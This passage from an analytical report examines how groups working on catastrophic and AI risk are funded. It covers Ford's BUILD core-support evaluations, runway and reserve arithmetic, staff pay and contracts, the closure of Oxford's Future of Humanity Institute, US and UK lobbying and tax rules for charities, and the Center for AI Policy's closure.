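Much of the deterioration is to be expected as grants run out. Some groups had hired people during the five years and then had to work out how to keep them. Bisiaux and colleagues found that some grantees started cutting back in the third year because they did not know what would follow the fifth, while others assumed that Ford would renew their grants. Treating a five-year grant as a three-year grant wastes a considerable part of its value, and Ford could have prevented some of this waste by announcing its decisions earlier.

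The share of grantees who felt more financially resilient than before BUILD may have hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues report a rise from 76% to 85%, but the earlier evaluation gave 83% for 2021, and 76% only for grantees in the Global South. Most of the reported rise may therefore come from an error or a change of sample.

Financial statements should be better evidence than opinions, but the evaluators could get very few. Bisiaux and colleagues examined statements from 37 grantees, all of which had enough cash to operate for between 4 and 20 months. These grantees had volunteered their accounts, and the evaluators warned that they were probably in better financial shape than the rest. The evaluators also divided each organisation's cash by its monthly expenses, which could count money that donors had tied to particular projects.

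The later evaluation used a stricter measure that counted only liquid, unrestricted assets. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues found enough data for 22 grantees. Unrestricted reserves grew at 17 and shrank at five, and the median organisation could operate for 10.4 months without new income. The average gain in runway was four months, but the median was only 0.9 months, because a few large increases pulled the average up. Among organisations whose reserves grew, the average increase was about twice the size of the BUILD grant, so other income must have paid for much of it.

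The evaluators considered the typical gain in reserves significant because Ford had earlier found that 40% of its grantees held less than three months' worth. The gain looks fairly modest for five years of flexible funding, although the grants were never meant only to build reserves.

### How far to trust the BUILD results

It is hard to say what these organisations would have achieved without BUILD. Ford chose them, often after years of working with them, and many would probably have done well on other funding. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues acknowledge that there was no control group and could not be one, and that they could not separate the effects of BUILD from those of other flexible grants some organisations held.

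Some funders could probably run an experiment to compare core support with project grants. A foundation that has already decided to support 60 organisations could give them all the same amount, choosing 30 by lottery to receive it as core support and giving the rest project grants. The organisations might not like this, and their influence on policy would still be hard to measure, but the foundation could compare staff turnover, reserves and the number of programmes each organisation started or closed. Without a comparison like this, a funder learns little except that grantees like flexible money, which was already widely accepted.

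The survey answers also came from organisations that might want more money from Ford, and were collected by evaluators whom Ford was paying. The evaluators found that grantees were equally likely to reply whether they had received further funding, had received nothing more or were still waiting to hear. This is reassuring about who answered, but the answers may not have been candid, since many non-profit leaders hold back when they talk to funders. The 83% is therefore probably best read as a measure of how much grantees valued the programme.

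There are some hints that the money itself mattered. Grantees that got more than 30% of their budget from BUILD credited it with a larger effect than others did, as did those whose grants started earliest. This is what one would expect if the programme worked, but also if organisations feel most grateful to their main donor.

Even a large effect would not show that lifting restrictions caused it. Bisiaux and colleagues thought long project grants or short flexible grants were unlikely to have achieved the same results. But every grantee received the whole package, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of unrestricted spending from the effects of the grant's length, its size or the advice that came with it.

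One grantee's comment suggests that some restriction on how a grant is spent may help. The organisation already had general support from other funders, but felt that spending it on management took money away from its programmes. BUILD set money aside for institutional strengthening, so the organisation could spend it on that without feeling guilty. Directors under pressure to deliver results may underspend on administration even when their grants allow it. Their organisations could benefit from a grant that pays specifically for a finance manager, even though it would be less flexible than core support.

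The evaluations are good evidence that core support is practical. Ford gave it to hundreds of very different organisations, and the evaluators found few that it suited badly. They also point out that a donor can lift restrictions without making a bigger grant. That may be enough to persuade a donor who already trusts an organisation's leaders and likes most of its work, but the evidence is much less helpful to a donor who is unsure about either.

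### What foundations do with these arguments

Foundation leaders surveyed for a 2020 Center for Effective Philanthropy study generally thought well of multiyear general operating support, but only a minority of grantees received it. The gap suggests that habit and caution limit core support as much as disagreement over the arguments does.

The Center's 2026 surveys give a similar impression of how foundations respond to pressure. After the US government cut budgets and changed policies affecting non-profits in 2025, 93% of about 180 foundation chief executives said they had changed their approach in at least one way. Nearly two-thirds had increased funding in at least one issue area. Yet only a third of the independent foundations reported paying out more in total than in previous years, so some of the increases were probably money moved from other areas. Among the chief executives, 53% named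 some form of risk aversion as a barrier.

These are also self-reports, this time from donors, who have reasons to look responsive. The surveys cover American philanthropy broadly, so they cannot show what the few funders of work on catastrophic risk do.

On November 9, 2026, the Ford Foundation (2026) announced that it would make flexible, multiyear funding standard across its whole portfolio. It promised to spend at least half of its annual programme grants budget on general operating support lasting three to five years. From 2028, it will also spend 5% of its programme budget on institutional strengthening, which it describes as an eightfold increase. Some of that money will go to organisations that provide legal, financial and security help to non-profits, including ones that Ford does not fund.

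Lake (2026) reports in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* that Ford expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027. If the programme budget is about that size, the minimum would be roughly $350 million a year.

The new minimum may not be an increase, however. When Darren Walker became Ford's president in 2013, only 20% of its grants were for general operating support, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program*. Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't* reports that by the time BUILD ended, a Ford spokesperson said over 80% of its grants were flexible and multiyear. The 80% may include kinds of flexible grant that the new minimum leaves out, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Ford could probably cut its flexible funding and still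 keep its promise. The promise is most useful as protection against a future president who prefers project grants.

Ford's 50% minimum does not guarantee core support to any particular grantee. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out that the minimum applies to the budget as a whole, so Ford could meet it with a few very large core grants and give everyone else project grants. Ford has not announced a start date. Few groups working on catastrophic risks are likely to benefit directly, since Ford's new strategy is mainly about democracy and inequality and the foundation does not accept unsolicited proposals.

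Noorain Khan, Ford's chief innovation officer, called it "a simple truth" that organisations do their best work when funders get out of the way, give flexible money over several years and help them build institutional strength. The BUILD evaluations are consistent with that, but they did not compare flexible grants with any other kind. They provide stronger evidence that grantees need to know early whether the money will continue. Ford's announcement sets a minimum length for the core grants that count towards its target, but it does not specify how long before a grant ends Ford will tell the recipient whether to expect another.

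## Hiring and paying staff on short grants

Think tanks usually hire policy advisers on open-ended contracts, because an adviser needs a year or two to learn the subject and get to know officials. The grant that pays her salary often lasts about a year. After that, the think tank has to pay her from savings or another grant.

### How early the next application has to go in

Suppose a group has $900,000 in unrestricted funds and spends $125,000 a month, so its money will last 7.2 months. Its funder takes five months to decide on an application, and the director has promised her staff two months' notice before any layoffs. To keep that promise, she needs the funder's answer within 5.2 months, so she has to apply within 0.2 months, or about six days.

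The director has C/B − d − n months left to apply to the funder, where C is the group's cash, B is its monthly spending, and d and n are the funder's decision time and the notice period in months. A fairly small change in any of these can make her late.

| Situation | Runway | When the director has to apply |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.2 months | Within six days |
| She hires one more researcher, for $12,500 a month | 6.5 months | Two weeks ago |
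| She sets aside $100,000 for the costs of closing | 6.4 months | 18 days ago |
| She raises pay, adding $17,500 a month | 6.3 months | Three weeks ago |
| The funder decides in two months | 7.2 months | Within 3.2 months |

American employers can generally dismiss people without notice, so the director could drop her promise and gain two months. Her staff would then have good reason to look for other jobs whenever a grant was about to end.

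A group whose only money is a one-year grant has to apply for the next one by the end of month five, so the funder will see results from less than half of the year it paid for. Five months is often too short to write a report, let alone find out whether anyone in government used it.

The calculation also assumes that the first application succeeds. The group needs 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 months of runway, or $1.5 million, to apply to a second funder after the first refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which researches risks from advanced AI, aims to keep 12 months of reserves and sought $400,000 partly for that purpose.

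Applying to both funders at once is quicker than applying to one after the other. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance of getting nothing falls from 40% with one application to 16% with two. If the second funder always makes the same decision as the first, the chance stays at 40%. The few funders in this field often know each other and read the same evaluations, so the true figure is probably in between.

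Longview Philanthropy says its fund for emerging risks can act on urgent opportunities within days. But the fund received only $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, which would pay for one group of this size for a year.

### A group with five months left

The Existential Risk Observatory, founded in Amsterdam in May 2021, tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, reported in about late 2024 that it had a runway of about five months. It had received only fairly modest grants from established funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If a funder took five months to decide and staff needed two months' notice, the organisation would have had to apply seven months before its money ran out, so it would already have been two months late.

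Barten's appeal also shows how a small group can end up asking donors to fund individual pieces of work. He offered an event for around $20,000, a policy paper for around $18,000, or roughly two leading media articles and ten supporting ones for $35,000. The event price included staff hours, so this funding would have helped pay salaries, but the group would have needed a steady supply of donors to keep a permanent employee. Barten wrote that extra funding would mostly let the group continue its existing work.

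The Observatory was still operating more than a year after its five months of runway would have ended. In January 2026, it and the campaign group PauseAI launched a benchmark meant to show how far AI is from being able to take over (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). That spring it was recruiting an intern and working with MIT FutureTech and FLI on a study of how researchers think AI could cause human extinction, according to its notice *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*. The notice gives no new runway figure, so the group may have become more secure or may still be getting by from grant to grant.

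A short runway is a poor predictor of closure because runway excludes all future income. It is a better guide to what a director can safely promise a new employee.

### Short contracts and unfilled posts

If a director starts recruiting when a one-year grant begins and takes three months to fill the post, she can guarantee the new researcher nine months' pay. On the same timings as before, she has to apply for more money two months after the researcher starts. She can offer a nine-month contract, which will put off many good candidates, or a permanent one that she may not be able to honour. She can also leave the post empty until she has more money.

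Groups with more money have similar trouble. Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for advanced AI, had enough to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It was in the middle of a hiring round with a strong pool of applicants, but thought it might have to hire fewer researchers than it considered best. It wanted $3.9 million to expand and to extend its runway to June 2027. This was a fundraising appeal, and every research group would like more researchers. Still, someone who joined in early 2026 would have had less than a year of pay already funded.

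At the end of 2025, ALTER, an Israeli group, had enough money to cover its basic work through most of 2026 (ALTER, 2025). It was looking for extra donations because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match them.

A very small group may never create a permanent post. The Odyssean Institute, a British charity, raised about £18,000 in July 2024 for work on wellbeing, which it hoped would lead to a citizens' assembly in West Africa. It completed a literature review but could not raise the money for the assembly.

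Short contracts can be useful when an employer chooses them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired researchers for two or three years at a time. Sandberg (2024), one of its earliest researchers, explains in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that dismissing people at Oxford was practically impossible, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thought that short contracts also discouraged careerists, though they presumably discouraged some people with children and mortgages too.

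Two or three years is long enough to judge a researcher's work. A nine-month contract that ends when a grant does gives much less evidence to the employer, who may have to let excellent researchers go as well as poor ones.

### How directors spend their time

In a small group, the director usually writes the grant applications and is often also the group's best-known expert. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) missed the $6 million target for its 2025 fundraiser and expected to spend a lot of time raising money in 2026 to keep a healthy runway, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

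In January 2026 a donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI could hardly have planned for these gifts. A director who had cancelled a hire in December because of the shortfall would have regretted it within weeks, but hiring in the hope of such gifts would usually have been reckless.

Open calls take more time in total because so many groups apply. In 2025, several funders created the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first call attracted nearly 500 applications, and it funded 12 projects (about 2.4% of applicants) with a total of $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

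If each application took 20 hours of work at $75 an hour, the applicants together would have spent 10,000 hours, worth $750,000, competing for $5.44 million. The average application would have cost $1,500 and brought in about $10,900, so applying would still have made sense for a typical group. But about 98% of applicants received nothing, so a group could not count on a grant to pay salaries.

A high rejection rate does not mean that a funder is doing anything wrong. Many of the 500 proposals may have been weak, and an open call gives groups without connections a chance they would not get from an invitation-only funder. A short first-stage form would keep that advantage and save most applicants many hours.

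Some directors also have to plan for several funding outcomes. Sentinel, a small group that forecasts catastrophes, said in a Manifund application that without a grant it would continue until the end of the year and approach two other funders. If both refused, it would try to support itself through subscriptions or by selling services to hedge funds, and if that failed it would close or shrink drastically. Each step would take time away from watching for catastrophes, and working for hedge funds might change what it forecasts.

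### Why it is hard to build reserves

Reserves would solve much of this, but groups have trouble saving. The hypothetical group with 7.2 months of runway needs another $600,000 to reach 12 months, and that money has to come from unrestricted income. If the group saves 5% of its $1.5 million annual budget, or $75,000 a year, it will reach 12 months in eight years, provided its spending does not grow.

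Donors may also give less to a group that has saved. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor listed the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as "Good but not funding-constrained" and chose other organisations working on AI risk instead. This is reasonable for one donor, because a gift probably achieves more at a group that would otherwise have to cancel something. But if every donor does this, a director who saves carefully will lose gifts to one who spends everything.

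A group that is short of money may not get a donation either. The same donor listed the Existential Risk Observatory among groups to fund "if I had more money". The Center for AI Policy, one of the top candidates, ran out of money the following year.

Reserves also tie up money that could pay for research now. If ten groups each raised their reserves by $600,000, donors would have $6 million sitting in bank accounts. Someone who expects the most dangerous period for AI to come within a few years has a good reason to object to this. It would be cheaper for funders to decide faster. If a funder took two months rather than five, the hypothetical group would need $375,000 less in reserve.

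Directors can make savings look less like spare money by publishing a savings target and explaining how they calculated it. A donor can then see whether the group has more than it needs, which is hard to tell from the balance alone.

### Whether policy groups need to pay more

Policy groups compete for staff with governments and AI companies, which pay very different salaries. In the US Office of Personnel Management's 2025 pay table for Washington, GS-13, a common grade for experienced analysts, started at $120,579, and nobody on the scale could earn more than $195,200. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to run its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. That is a senior job, so its salary is a poor guide to what a junior policy researcher at an AI company earns.

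A group with a budget of $1.5 million could match the federal pay scale for many of its posts, but paying one person OpenAI's advertised salary would take 37% of that budget. Higher pay can help a think tank compete with a government department, but no plausible increase will let it outbid an AI company for someone who mainly wants money.

Many people in the field care about more than pay. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history from November 2024, Ough writes that Oxford's pay scale limited what FHI could offer its administrators, who could have earned vast corporate salaries. One Yale law graduate started by volunteering for basic office work. FHI could attract such people with interesting colleagues, no teaching duties and Oxford's name. An unknown group in Washington with six months of funding has less to offer. There is also no record of who turned FHI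 down because of the pay.

Relying on staff's devotion is also risky. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left in June 2022, the faculty that housed the institute seconded a part-time administrator who worked only a fraction of her hours.

The main objection to higher pay is that it raises costs that are hard to reduce later. Suppose a group has ten employees, each costing $105,000 a year. A 20% rise adds $210,000 a year. If each departure costs the group half a year's pay in recruitment and lost work, the rise has to prevent four departures a year to pay for itself, which seems like a lot for ten people. But if an adviser's contacts in Congress leave with her and losing her costs the group two years' pay, preventing one such departure a year is enough.

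On these numbers, paying a few hard-to-replace people more looks better than raising all salaries, though it may annoy the other staff. The group could also offer a bonus to employees who stay until the end of a grant. This would cost the same as a pay rise that year, without committing the group to paying it again.

Another objection is that higher pay makes a group slightly more dependent on its donors. If one donor gives $1.2 million of a $1.5 million budget and pays for all of a $210,000 rise, its share goes from 80% to 82%. The larger problem is that if the donor leaves, the group will have more money to replace and will have to cut pay or dismiss staff.

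Short grants also make the same salary less attractive. If an employee has a 30% chance of losing her job at the end of the year, and would need three months to find another, she can expect to lose 0.9 months' pay. A group would have to pay her about 7.5% more to make up for this, and more if she dislikes risk. A funder could get much the same result by promising a second year early, but it could not then stop paying if the work turned out badly.

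People who leave for government or industry can still help the cause. According to GovAI (2025), an AI policy research centre, alumni of its programmes that year went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. A donor who wants well-informed officials may welcome these moves, even if the director has to hire a replacement.

### When the host will not hire

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2005 with three years of funding. In its early days it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. Anders Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, but it could not spend much of the money it had for hiring.

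A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It later allowed some exceptions, but lead researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023, according to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

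FHI's runway, its cash divided by its spending, would have been a badly misleading measure of its health. If half of an institute's staff leave and it cannot replace them, its spending falls and its runway gets longer, even though the institute is failing. The short contracts that had helped FHI to part with weak researchers probably also made it easier for the faculty to run the institute down, because the faculty could let the contracts expire.

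The faculty's rules also affected new work. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a Covid-19 forecasting project and wanted to expand it to warn of a second wave, but the expansion never happened. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

Most of this account comes from FHI's side. The former staff Ough interviewed believed the faculty wanted to throttle their work. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university gave only a general statement. Bostrom said Oxford's stated reason for the closure was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

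FHI was also difficult for the university to host. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Another senior colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned in 2021 in a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg accepts that the institute put too little effort into university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research centre in the same faculty, was still operating when Ough wrote.

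FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. Staff also considered moving to another department or leaving Oxford, but many valued their connection with the university. FHI's largest team left in 2021 and became GovAI. As an independent organisation, GovAI has to run its own payroll, but it can decide whom to employ. It planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026.

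## How tax and lobbying law shape who can pay for advocacy

A policy group that sets up on its own in the US has to choose a tax category, which affects how much it can lobby and who can easily give it money. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit. The law does limit lobbying by a 501(c)(3), but the limits are looser than they sound, partly because a lot of work that influences policy does not legally count as lobbying.

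### What counts as lobbying

The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* gives the federal definition of lobbying. Talking or writing to legislators or their staff is direct lobbying only if the message refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. The legislation can be a proposal that hasn't been introduced yet. Contact with other officials also counts if they may help to write the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. An appeal to the public is grass-roots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number.

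Suppose Congress is considering a bill to require safety tests for AI models.

| What the group does | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Asks a senator's adviser to support the bill | Yes, direct |
| Offers a committee testimony against the bill, without an invitation | Yes, direct |
| Gives a senator a paper on AI risks that takes no view on any bill or proposal | No |
| Praises the bill in its newsletter | No |
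| Praises the bill in its newsletter and asks readers to call their senators | Yes, grass-roots |
| Sends an agency detailed rules for carrying out the bill after it passes | No |

The last line is especially useful to think tanks, because agencies often settle the technical details of a law. A group can spend all year arguing with officials about how to test models without using any of its lobbying allowance.

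A report that supports a bill can also be exempt if it is "nonpartisan analysis". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), such a report may argue for one side if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. It may name the undecided senators on a committee, but it may not tell readers to write to them.

Another exemption covers technical advice, but only if a committee or other government body asks for it in writing. If a senator's office phones a think tank for its opinion of a bill, the reply is lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis.

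Exempt research can become lobbying depending on how a group later uses it. In one example in the regulations, an organisation writes a balanced report mainly for a campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The cost of preparing the report becomes a lobbying expense. If the organisation had first sent the report to universities and newspapers without the letter, only the cost of the mailing would have counted.

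Lobbying costs include staff time and a proportionate share of overhead, according to *Grants & Lobbying* (2024) by the Alliance for Justice, which advises non-profits on advocacy law. A policy group therefore needs to record how its advisers spend their hours, and this record-keeping is another indirect cost.

### How much a 501(c)(3) may spend

By default, a charity can lobby only as an insubstantial part of its activities, and there is no fixed figure for what counts as insubstantial. It can instead opt for a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code by sending a one-page form to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The limit depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", broadly what it spends on its charitable work.

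The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale. The calculation below applies it to a 501(c)(3) with $3.87 million of qualifying expenditure, the same amount as the AI Policy Institute's base budget for 2026.

| Part of the expenditure | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
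| Remaining $2.37 million | 5% | $118,500 |
| Total | 8.9% | $343,500 |

No more than a quarter of the limit, in this case $85,875, may go on grass-roots lobbying, according to a guide by Political Law Briefing (2026).

An adviser who costs $150,000 a year including overhead, and spends a quarter of her time asking for votes on particular bills, uses $37,500 of the limit. The group could employ nine such advisers without exceeding the limit, which is probably more than it would want, so a research think tank is unlikely to reach it. An advocacy group running advertisements that ask voters to call Congress could use up $85,875 in a few weeks.

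The limit also grows more slowly than the budget. If the group doubled its spending to $7.74 million, it could spend $537,000 on lobbying, or 6.9% of the total. The maximum is $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. These rules can matter to a small group with a fiscal sponsor, because the group is usually legally part of the sponsor and shares one limit with all the sponsor's other projects.

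A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess. If it lobbies too much over four years, it can lose its tax exemption.

### What a private foundation may fund

Private foundations are also 501(c)(3) organisations, but they usually get their money from one person, family or company, and they face stricter rules. A foundation must pay tax on any money it spends on lobbying or earmarks for lobbying by others. Earmarking means agreeing, orally or in writing, that the recipient will use the grant to lobby.

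However, a foundation can give core support to a public charity that lobbies. Public charities are 501(c)(3)s that are not private foundations, and they include most American think tanks. The foundation owes no tax on the grant even if the charity said in advance that it lobbies and later spends the money on lobbying. The IRS (2004) confirmed this in a letter. The letter was not a formal ruling, but the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the same rule.

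Project grants need a little more care because the foundation must not earmark the money for lobbying, and its grants to the project for the year must not exceed the part of the budget set aside for other activities. If a project costs $200,000 and the charity expects to spend $20,000 of that on lobbying, the foundation can safely grant up to $180,000. If it grants the full $200,000, it owes tax on the extra $20,000.

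The foundation can rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In another example in the regulations, a charity budgets $50,000 of a $100,000 annual project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on it. The foundation owes no tax on the $40,000 it gave that year. If it pays another $40,000 after learning of the extra lobbying, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

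Each foundation applies this test separately. AFJ gives the example of a $100,000 project that includes $30,000 for lobbying. Two foundations can give $50,000 each, because neither grant exceeds the $70,000 of non-lobbying costs, and together the grants cover the whole project, including the lobbying. A group with only one funder could get at most $70,000 under this test and would have to find the other $30,000 elsewhere.

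The rules make core support the simplest way for a foundation to help a group that lobbies. Suppose a biosecurity group plans a $200,000 campaign for a bill, including $150,000 for lobbying. A foundation could give at most $50,000 as a project grant. If it gave $200,000 of core support instead, the group could decide to spend all of it on the campaign, as long as it stayed within its own lobbying limit and had not agreed with the foundation beforehand to use the money this way.

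### Why cautious funders still forbid lobbying

The law does not require foundations to ban lobbying in their grants to public charities, and AFJ calls such bans "unnecessarily restrictive". But AFJ's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that many funders include them in any grant that is not general support, because they worry that the IRS might treat the grant as earmarked for lobbying.

Some of this caution probably comes from incentives inside the foundation. A lawyer who approves a grant that leads to a tax penalty will have to explain it, while nobody is likely to complain about a bill that failed because a grantee could not lobby for it. Core support also has risks. A programme officer who discusses forthcoming bills with grantees might say something that looks like an oral agreement, and the foundation has less control if the grantee uses the money to campaign for something controversial.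 A funder may also want a ban on lobbying because it can help a piece of research look impartial.

A ban matters little to a group with plenty of other money to spend on lobbying. But if grants with bans cover $3.7 million of the $3.87 million budget, the group has only $170,000 it could use for lobbying, about half of what the law allows, and it probably needs some of that for overhead. During working hours, an adviser whose whole salary comes from a grant with a ban can brief a senator's staff on engineered viruses, but generally cannot ask them to support a bill on the subject.

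### Why 501(c)(4) groups are harder to finance

A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit. It can also take part in election campaigns, as long as this is not its primary activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A 501(c)(3) cannot campaign for or against candidates. The freedoms of a 501(c)(4) appeal to groups that mainly want to change the law. The Center for AI Policy, for example, was a 501(c)(4).

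Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups are not tax-deductible, which makes large gifts to them more expensive than gifts to a 501(c)(3). Since the start of 2026, American donors have been able to deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can deduct all but $25,000. This saves her $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which would have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to be the better choice.

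This disadvantage disappears for some smaller gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 to charity in a year gets no deduction, because the total does not exceed the 0.5% threshold. She may as well give to whichever group she thinks is better. But a 501(c)(4) would need many such donors to pay a staff of ten.

A foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) only for charitable or educational work, and the grant agreement has to forbid lobbying. The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means making all reasonable efforts to ensure that the group spends the money properly. It could pay a 501(c)(4) to write a report on nuclear accidents, for example, but could not give it the kind of core support that a 501(c)(3) can use for lobbying.

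Similar problems affect donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors hold with a public charity. The donor gets a deduction when she puts money in and recommends grants later. The United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) imposes a 20% tax on the charity holding the account if it makes a grant to a 501(c)(4), unless the grant is for a charitable purpose and the charity exercises expenditure responsibility. A donor who has put most of her giving budget into such an account can't easily use that money to pay for lobbying.

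A large donor can avoid many of these limits by keeping money in several types of legal entity. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the grants it recommends come from sources including a public charity, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation and a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. If Coefficient Giving turns down a lobbying group, tax law is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. The same is true when a foundation refuses core support to a 501(c)(3) that campaigns for strict limits on AI, since the law would allow the grant.

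One fundraising advantage of a 501(c)(4) is that it does not have to publish its donors' names, and some people will give only if they can stay anonymous. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that secrecy becomes more of a problem when such groups pass money to super PACs, political committees that normally have to name their funders. Public First Action, an advocacy group working on AI, has done this. Anonymous money may also make legislators more suspicious of a group's advice.

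### Running a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) together

Some organisations set up both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The 501(c)(3) can use tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants for research, public education and a limited amount of lobbying, while the 501(c)(4) does the rest of the lobbying with money from other sources.

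A charity and its sister 501(c)(4) can share employees, but each has to pay its share of the cost. Suppose an adviser's salary and benefits come to $150,000, her share of overhead is $45,000, and she spends 40% of her time working for the 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) should pay 40% of the total, or $78,000. If it leaves out overhead, it pays only $60,000 and the charity has to cover the other $18,000. The charity would in effect be subsidising the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, which could use up part of the charity's own lobbying limit or break the terms of its grants. The charity also has to keep the two organisations' work separate in its reports to funders.

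Sharing staff between a charity and a 501(c)(4) can make their jobs less secure. If the 501(c)(4) funds 40% of an adviser's post and has two months of runway, she will soon lose that funding, even if the charity has twelve months. The charity can keep her on full pay only if it has enough suitable work for her and money it is free to spend on that work. A director who adds the two bank balances will overestimate how long the organisations can pay their staff.

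A second organisation also needs its own board, accounts and tax return. Suppose these cost $40,000 a year, and a charity with $3.87 million of qualifying expenditure wants to spend $500,000 on lobbying. That is $156,500 above its limit, so the new organisation would add about 26% to the cost of the extra lobbying. The charity could instead exceed the limit and pay about the same amount in tax, $39,125, but doing so every year would put its exemption at risk. A group that wants to lobby only a little more than the limit allows might do better to move some of its effort from bills to regulations.

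### The rules in the UK

Charities in England and Wales have no fixed spending limit on political activity. According to the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity cannot exist to change the law, but it may try to change the law in support of a charitable purpose. It can spend all its resources on political activity for a time, as long as this does not become its only continuing activity. Political activity is defined more broadly than lobbying is in the US, since it includes attempts to change government policies and decisions as well as laws. A charity can work alongside a non-charitable campaign group, and the two may share staff and directors. As in the US, the campaign group is harder to fund. A charity can claim an extra 25p from the tax authority for every £1 that taxpayers give through Gift Aid (*Get funding to start a charity*,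 2013), but a non-charitable group cannot. Under the Commission's June 2026 guidance, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, grant-making charities must also restrict any grant to a non-charity, and may give unrestricted grants only to charities whose purposes are the same as or narrower than their own. A foundation set up solely to reduce risks from AI would therefore have to restrict its grant to a think tank that also worked on nuclear weapons, even if it preferred to give core support.

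## How funders judge policy work, and why the Center for AI Policy closed

A funder that can legally pay for policy work still has to decide whether a group is good at it. A group that lobbies for safer AI can count its meetings, but it usually can't show that they changed anything. By comparison, a charity that hands out bed nets can count the nets within a year and malaria cases some time later.

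The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American 501(c)(4), closed in 2025 after most of the field's main funders turned it down. Its executive director and a former employee published long accounts of what happened, including some of the funders' letters. The accounts show how funders reach these decisions and how little a group may learn about the reasons.

### Why policy work is hard to measure

A donor can learn little about a policy group's effectiveness from whether a bill it supports passes, because Congress passes few laws and several groups usually push for the same bill. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a group is effective, and a bill has a 22% chance of passing if it is and a 20% chance if the group is useless. The donor should raise her estimate to about 52% if the bill passes and lower it to about 49% if it fails. Yet the two extra percentage points could be well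 worth paying for if the bill would help prevent a catastrophe.

Much of the credit for policy work is also private. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported that three congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, but he wouldn't name them because that would break Washington's norms. A donor who knew which offices to ask could do so in confidence, but congressional staff have little reason to criticise people who help them for free.

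The public evidence of CAIP's influence is weaker. CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments. His letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. CAIP may have influenced the letter, or Kean's staff may have picked up phrases that many people in the field were using.

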